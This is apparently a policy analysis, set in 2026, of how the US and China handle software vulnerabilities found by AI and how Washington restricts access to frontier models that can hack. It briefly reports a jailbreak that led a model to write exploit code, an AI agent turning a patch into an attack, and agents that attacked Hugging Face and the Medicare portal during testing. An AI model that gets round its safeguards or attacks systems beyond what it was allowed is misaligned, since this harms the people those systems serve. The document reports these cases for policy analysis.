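The danger of states keeping software flaws secret became obvious in 2017. In April, hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. In May, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used the tool in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many of the victims had not installed it.

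### The American process

In November 2017 the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide together whether to report a flaw. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. The White House did so partly in response to allegations that attackers had used flaws the government withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017).

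The charter, White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. It sets out these steps:

1. The agency that learns of the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to report or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
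3. If they disagree, their experts meet within seven business days and look for a consensus.
4. If they find none, the Equities Review Board votes. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

The board's members come from the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, along with the CIA, the office of the director of national intelligence and the White House budget office. No company or outside expert has a vote.

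The default is to report a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The board's members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or police work, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. If the board decides to keep a flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

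There are exceptions for sensitive operations and for flaws covered by agreements with partners, such as a foreign government or a contractor. The agency involved reports these flaws only to the board's chair, while the other members learn how many there are. A classified annex sets out the details. The order of June 2026 lets AI developers give the government early access to their models under nondisclosure terms. Flaws that the NSA finds with such a model might therefore count as covered by a partner agreement, and outsiders could not tell whether they did.

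The process is also slow compared with automated searching. In fiscal year 2023, the government reported 39 flaws through it, according to a count the intelligence director's office later released. By early November 2026, Anthropic's research systems alone had helped find more than 5,000 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to Inc. Russia. A board of ten agencies cannot debate that many flaws one at a time. It would have to set rules for whole classes of flaws, such as automatically reporting every flaw in widely used web software.

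### China's two-day rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies that make network products to pass any report of a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the same deadline for companies that run networks. When a foreign researcher tells Tencent about a flaw in WeChat, for example, Tencent has two days to tell the ministry, whether or not it has a fix.

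The rules also bar researchers in China from telling any organisation or person overseas about a flaw, except the product's manufacturer, according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021). Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

The defensive case for this is that a ministry that hears about flaws early can warn power companies and hospitals, and can press slow manufacturers to repair their products. People abroad fear that state hackers see the reports too. Experts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suspect that the ministry's database has supplied Chinese hackers with many of their zero-days, according to B2B Cyber Security. The suspicion is based on the rules and on the hackers' steady supply of new flaws, which they could also have found or bought themselves.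 It is still reasonable, because there is no safeguard against such sharing that outsiders can check.

AI probably makes the rule more valuable to the Chinese government. As Chinese companies scan their products with better models, they will find more flaws, and the government will know about each one before most users can install a fix. The United States has no equivalent rule, so an American company that finds a flaw in its own product can repair it without telling the government.

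### How long a flaw stays secret

An agency gains little by hiding a flaw that its rivals already know, so the case for secrecy depends largely on how often others find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15 to 20%. Companies pay researchers to search products like these, so duplicate discoveries are more likely there. Both figures may be too low, because neither study could count the flaws an intelligence agency should worry about most, those that a rival has also found and kept secret.

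Suppose that others have a chance *r* of finding a given flaw in any one year. The flaw then stays secret for a year with probability 1−*r*, and for *t* years with probability (1−*r*)^*t*. The chance that someone else finds it within *t* years is 1−(1−*r*)^*t*, which gives these results:

| Yearly rate | Within one month | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 5.7% | 16% |
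| 20% (top of the Herr estimate) | 1.8% | 20% | 49% |
| 50% (an illustration) | 5.6% | 50% | 87.5% |

At RAND's rate, an agency could keep a flaw for three years and probably remain the only one to know about it. At a rate of 50%, another party would almost certainly know about it by then, and banks and ministries in the agency's own country would have been exposed to that party without warning.

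Nobody has measured the rate since AI models became good at finding flaws, but it has very likely risen. In November 2026, two researchers at the company Calif used AI to find Java4Shell, a serious flaw in software that runs on many corporate servers. Calif says that the search took an hour, a working exploit took two more, and the AI cost less than $200. That figure covers one successful search and doesn't account for any that failed. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) adds that the flaw is tricky to exploit and depends on particular processors. Still, any spy service that had been saving this flaw lost it when two researchers found it on a very small budget.

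The formula assumes a steady rate of discovery, but AI may make discoveries come in bursts. A flaw that only the newest model can find might stay secret until a rival gets a comparable model, which could then find a whole stockpile of such flaws within weeks. An agency that knows roughly how far behind its rivals are could judge fairly well when to report the flaws it holds. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the newest models, it would have less than a year to do so.

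None of this rules out keeping a flaw for a short time. Even at 50% a year, the chance of rediscovery in one month is about the same as RAND's estimate for a full year. A month or two can be enough for spying. A suspected Chinese espionage group called Armory Castle exploited a zero-day in VMware vCenter, a program for managing virtual computers, for more than two months before the manufacturer released a fix. An agency with a specific target could do the same and then report the flaw. The American charter's yearly review suits the old rates better than the new ones. At 50%, others would find half of the retained flaws before the board looked at them again, so a monthly review would make more sense.

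AI also makes flaws easier to replace, so an agency gives up less when it reports one. But if a program has so many flaws that the agency can quickly find another, its rivals can too, and repairing one does little to protect the program's users.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order of June 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to form its clearinghouse for flaws, and the White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising flaws from several industries. It did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or how many had been fixed.

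In August CISA described how Gold Eagle handles reports of software flaws. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaws are real and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE, an existing system that Carnegie Mellon University runs. Specialists there can then work with the software's maker and agree on when to publish the flaw.

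Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), and unfixed flaws are piling up. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for reporting flaws, noted in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that software makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic had not updated part of that dashboard since May, so the true number of patched flaws may have been higher, but even several times as many would have left most of the flaws unfixed.

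Experts disagree about whether the government should run an AI-powered clearinghouse for software flaws. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the private sector is doing a great job and the government should rebuild CISA instead, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favours a decentralised system, and cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could help if it spares volunteer programmers from false and duplicate reports and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she doubts that the specialists at Carnegie Mellon have enough analysts, and thinks researchers don't trust the Treasury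 as they trust those specialists and CISA.

A government's information about which flaws its enemies are using is the one thing a private clearinghouse can't easily supply. Gold Eagle would be worth having if it mostly told hospitals and utilities which repairs were urgent, even if it never checked any reports.

Its database is also an obvious target. A rival that broke in would get a list of unrepaired flaws in American software without having to search for them. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November. Those systems are separate from VINCE, but the breach probably made it harder for the Treasury to persuade companies to trust it with their secrets.

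Banks also worry about who in the government will see their reports. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* against sharing flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". The Treasury had promised banks that it would keep their scan results from regulators, but Gold Eagle is meant to share findings between agencies. The Treasury must consult the NSA, among other agencies, and the order contains no rule against using a reported flaw for spying before a fix is ready. American officials who criticise China's database would have a stronger case if they published such a rule.

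### The leaked PHP flaws

In October 2026 researchers using AI found two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. People who know about such a flaw normally agree to keep it secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. News of PHP2Shell reached Hacker News, a popular discussion site, a day early, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

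Security companies then competed to reproduce the flaws and publish first. According to the internet company Akamai, one researcher published a reconstruction before the patch existed, and attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew about the problem. On October 21 the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take vulnerable systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

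The feared wave of attacks did not come, at least in the first days. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. At the end of the month, security teams were still struggling to show that the flaws were as dangerous on ordinary websites as people had feared. The quick repairs may have prevented attacks, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit.

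The leak shows that the usual method of disclosure has become fragile. Embargoes have no legal force and depend on everyone involved keeping a promise. When someone broke an embargo, attackers used to get a head start of days, but they still had to write an exploit in that time. AI has cut that work to hours. Clearinghouses that give more companies advance notice will make leaks more likely, so for the worst flaws it may be safer to tell very few people and release the fix quickly.

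### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, several large American organisations lost important systems. Their explanations differed, and so did the evidence that AI had anything to do with it:

| Organisation | What happened | Explanation given | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and office services failed for nearly a day | A problem from an earlier network upgrade, "not related to cyber or AI" | None made public |
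| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | Maintenance sent too much traffic to old routers | None made public |
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers had trouble reaching their money | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | Reported by people close to talks with Congress |
| NSA | Its internal classified network went offline | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Confirmed by the director of national intelligence |

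Officials denied that anyone had attacked these systems. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information connecting the failures to each other or to a malign actor. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called them separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, and ruled out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. None of the affected organisations described its outage as an attack.

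The evidence is clearest for the NSA. Clayton said on television that its systems had failed to restart properly after engineers patched the PHP flaws. The agency might have wanted such a flaw for spying, but it depended on the same software as everyone else and had to repair it in a hurry.

The evidence that rushed patches caused the banks' outages comes mainly from unnamed sources. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed patches were to blame. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), the office of Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, gives the same account of what the NSA and the banks said. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks,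 2026) reports that by November 18 officials and lawmakers were coming to agree that patching was the likely cause of the outages in general.

Patching was one cause of the outages, probably at the banks and almost certainly at the NSA. The Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times also attributed the outages at airlines and tech companies to patches for AI-found flaws, which is too broad. The aviation failure had a different explanation, Microsoft denied any connection, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found no public proof that such patches had caused all the outages.

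The amount of patching makes it plausible that patches caused the recent tech outages. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos exposed. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told The Business Times that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

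The government explained the outages badly. Rubio and Clayton were probably right that no single attacker was behind them, but separate failures can come from the same pressure to repair old systems quickly. Officials took days to say so, and the NSA's talk of routine maintenance sounded evasive once Clayton had blamed emergency repairs. Even close allies of President Trump accused the administration of lying or hiding the cause, while Trump said "things like that happen". Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) criticised the administration for working harder on its message than on security. CISA had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took office, and the White House had proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million.

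On November 19 the White House removed Cairncross as national cyber director and named Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as the replacement. ABC News' *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026) quotes a source as saying Trump believed Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". Senators had raised the same concern before they confirmed Cairncross, so it hardly explains the timing. The outages probably do, though Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues and technology companies over how closely to oversee AI models. Davies has run cybersecurity for large companies, which is useful experience for installing thousands of patches without breaking anything. But the national cyber director does not run the systems that failed and can't test patches for companies such as banks.

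### Which flaws to fix first

Slowing down all repairs would be dangerous. Google's researchers found at least one hacking operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, so publishing a fix also endangers everyone who has not installed it. Yet in a European Union survey reported in an earlier *Week in review* from Help Net Security, 45% of IT service providers had taken more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

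Most flaws are not urgent. Researchers had publicly disclosed roughly 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to the security company VulnCheck. Some attacks go unnoticed, and nobody can predict exactly which flaws attackers will exploit, but even a rough ranking of flaws by urgency would let a bank test most of its patches properly.

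A government that finds flaws with AI could also spread out its reports. Suppose the NSA found 500 flaws, reported the worst immediately and held the rest for a month so that engineers could keep up. At the illustrative 50% yearly rate, other parties would find about 28 of every 500 flaws in that month, a risk that may be acceptable if the delay avoids another week of failed systems. But a queue of unreported flaws is also a stockpile, and a spy agency would be tempted to use it. It would be better for CISA, which does no spying, to decide how long to hold each flaw.

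## How the United States controls access to its most capable models

Slow repairs matter less if attackers can't get the models that are best at exploiting flaws. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government tried three ways of limiting those models to trusted users. Anthropic chose who could use its strongest model, the White House asked developers to submit new models for review before release, and the Commerce Department used export law to block foreigners' access.

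### Anthropic chooses its users

By April 7, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, rather than the public, so they could search their own systems for flaws, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair flaws before hackers had a comparable model.

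Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120 organisations. The White House opposed this on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that some officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The NSA was already using the model, so these officials may have feared that new customers would slow the government's work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint".

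The expansion came a month later, after talks with the government, and was about twice as large as the one Anthropic had first proposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members across more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new members were in the power, water and healthcare sectors. By then, the original members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

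European governments had spent the spring asking to join. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) warned that exclusion could deepen Europe's dependence on American technology companies. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks use. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, held talks with Anthropic but could not test the model. The Decoder reported that the agency's head, Claudia Plattner, said such tools had profound implications for national and European security and sovereignty.

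Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI then offered the European Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed around June 1 to give ENISA access to Mythos, which would make it the first EU body with access.

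Being left out probably hurt the Europeans less than the complaints suggest, because a bank in Frankfurt gets the same Windows fixes from Microsoft as a bank in New York. The Europeans lost most on software they had written themselves, which an American company had little reason to search for flaws. They also had to rely on Anthropic's account of how dangerous the model was. Britain did not have to, because AISI had tested the model in April.

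Project Glasswing's main weakness is that it is too small. It has 200 members, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced tools. However, each new member gives hackers another place to steal access from. In October Anthropic moved members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

The restriction also lasts only as long as every developer with such a model wants it to. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and said some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic itself held back only briefly, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, but adds safeguards that block dangerous requests. A week earlier, Anthropic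 had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that had. That statement may have been cautious, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, but it would have given a nervous official good reason to doubt the new safeguards.

### A voluntary review with secret rules

The government's own reviews began with CAISI, which signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 of June 2 gave the most important decision to the NSA instead of a civilian body such as NIST, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out.

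Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides based on the classified hacking test, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. A draft of the order had set 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. Because the partners get access after the government does, the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

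The order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement for new models, according to the text in the Federal Register. People often describe this as a ban on mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies free to use their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

A company that takes part may get closer help from security agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the company may also face probing questions about how it built and trained the model, and that the details it hands over could attract hackers to the government's systems.

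Officials finished the detailed framework by its deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They then refused to publish it. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Only participating companies would see the details, which left allied governments unsure of its contents, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports.

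Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about an August 4 meeting at the White House, where the big developers agreed to the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies would review the models. They wanted models as close to launch as possible, and would keep them in secure facilities where even the developer's employees would have limited access.

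The critics come from both parties. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to run reviews publicly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups had asked for the framework to be published. The White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Gizmodo.

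Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but an enemy would probably learn little from the definition of "state-of-the-art" or the name of the office that receives the model. A small developer needs to know both before it can plan a launch.

The framework's reported terms have two larger gaps. It seems to leave out open-weight models, for which a review before release would be most useful because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. A voluntary American review was never likely to cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, but it could have covered American ones. The review also starts very late, once models are ready to launch, so it would have come after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during testing and training.

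In September the White House applied the same idea to an ally, the United Kingdom. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the national cyber director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the United States had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy hadn't stopped AISI from helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June.

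The request weakened the reviews. AISI is much better funded than CAISSI and still publishes its findings, but it could not look for problems in a model while it waited for access. A short American head start might have justified the delay if officials had used the time to repair government systems, but they did not say how long the wait would be.

Britain regained access in October after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that countries relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

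The White House has since relied more on companies to check themselves. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which President Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord closely resembles a pledge President Joe Biden obtained in 2023, but adds outside experts who would work inside the companies and could raise the alarm (Sanger, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026). On December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Audits by firms the companies choose are better than no audits, but they give the government no say over who gets a model.

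### The export order of June 12

Export law gave the government a say in who can access the most capable models. The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a specific export now needs a licence. Sending a letter is much faster than publishing a rule, and the company must comply immediately.

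American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, because the person could take the knowledge home. If a model is controlled technology and using it counts as receiving it, a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office needs a licence to use Claude.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took that position in a letter to Anthropic on June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. It arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. Access came back in stages:

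| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Cleared for more than 100 American companies and agencies |
| June 30 | Export controls end, with public access from July 1 | Export controls end, but most foreign partners still wait |
| September | Open to the public | ENISA gets access |

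The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile users could do the same, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Officials had some reason to hurry. Because the two models are the same underneath, anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have had Mythos 5, and finding out how far the Amazon technique could defeat them would have taken time. The June 2 order gave the government no power to stop a release, and Bove adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The letter's legal argument was that military intelligence services in countries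 such as China and Russia might obtain the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence. It said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because none can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

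According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested eight other models on the exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight could produce it. They included one of Anthropic's own smaller models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's quick retreat suggests that officials came to accept at least part of it. If the result is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese model already offered.

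Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could still have tried to jailbreak Fable 5, while a French engineer repairing hospital software would have lost access. The jailbreak doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos 5, because that model's users were selected partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards. To justify that restriction, the government needed to argue that a partner's foreign staff might pass the model's abilities to a hostile state, and it offered no public evidence that anyone had done so.

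### Whether using a model is an export

The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name the item. An earlier rule, issued under Biden in January 2025 and no longer enforced, had covered a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Claude's customers never receive the weights. They type requests and get answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers.

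Commerce had previously treated that kind of remote use as outside its authority. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks it now. The military intelligence rules apply to particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using them against all foreigners.

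The government could answer that Mythos 5 is unlike the office software in those old opinions. A working exploit is as useful to a spy who reads it in a chat window as to one who downloads it. That is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that existing law covers access through a chat window. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, but the government withdrew the controls before the end of June, which probably left the court with little to decide.

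Anthropic does not object to the government blocking dangerous releases, but it wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November, would create such a process. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their models before release for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend once, and would generally have to follow its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. Such a deadline would have been useful in June, when Anthropic could not tell customers how long the shutdown would last.

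### What the order achieved and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The safeguard also interrupts ordinary programming work more often, including some that defenders do. CAISI tested the old and new versions and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. So the direct gain in security was small, and Anthropic could have made the same repair while Fable 5 was still running.

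The restrictions increased the government's influence over AI developers. Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with officials, according to DW. Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing, though part of this continued work it was already doing. On June 26, another developer limited its new models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce spokespeople presented the two weeks as a success that kept America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", Fortune (2026) reported. After June, any developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review knew that the government could block access to its best product within an afternoon.

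American defenders lost little. Two weeks without a model might have delayed the discovery of about 2,000 serious flaws, since Glasswing's first members had been finding perhaps 1,000 a week. But members probably still had Mythos Preview, because Anthropic left its other models running, and software makers were already behind on repairing known flaws. Companies faced new legal work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

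The restrictions affected foreign defenders much more than American ones. The June 26 clearance covered American organisations and their foreign employees, but not organisations abroad. The formal withdrawal on June 30 ended the licence requirement even for "deemed exports", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic still coordinated with the government before restoring Mythos 5 to partners overseas. AISI was using the model by late July, but ENISA got it only in September, three months late and without the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported. ENISA was waiting on an informal understanding between Anthropic and the White House, whereas a licence system at least produces a decision that a company can challenge in court.

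Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss of access held back allies' cyber capabilities. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week of the order, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Some called the order an own goal that weakened the allies' shared defences. Those defences depend on allies sharing information about intrusions and flaws, and an agency has less reason to build its work around an American tool if it can lose its best one overnight.

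The order was therefore a poor response to this jailbreak, since it caused more disruption than its gains justified. Officials could probably have obtained most of the same promises by requesting the new safeguard and threatening to send a letter. A letter limited to users in China and Russia would also have matched the stated fear much better. The order might have looked better if the Amazon technique had turned out to be universal. Two weeks without Fable 5 would then have been a modest loss, though officials would still have needed a reason to cut off ENISA.

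European officials are preparing for another interruption. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for dependable access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The German Marshall Fund thinks Europe can't achieve full technological independence and expects governments to move their most sensitive work to European systems first. It also notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and an American export order can't cut off access to them.

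## Keeping AI capability from a rival state

The United States can't switch off a Chinese model, so it tries to slow down the companies that build them. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI. But a rival that wants a model good at hacking has several ways to get one:

| Route | Main American control | Ways around it |
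|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Export licences | Smuggling through resellers in other countries |
| Renting computing power abroad | Since November 2026, licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Intermediaries, or small amounts at several unconnected sites |
| Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs | Developers' monitoring and bans, backed by a threat of sanctions | Fake accounts |
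| Stealing a model's weights | Criminal law and the developer's own security | Hacking, or help from an employee |
| Developing its own models | Limits on who can have advanced chips made | Chinese-made chips and designs that need less computing |

Export law does little to prevent the theft of AI models. In November the Commerce Department formally dropped the unenforced Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but spies would have ignored the control anyway. The main protection is the developer's own security, which may not be strong enough, judging by the weaknesses OpenAI found around its training systems in September.

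### Buying and smuggling chips

The H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application separately and requires proof that American buyers have enough chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which China still can't buy. The US government takes 25% of the sales.

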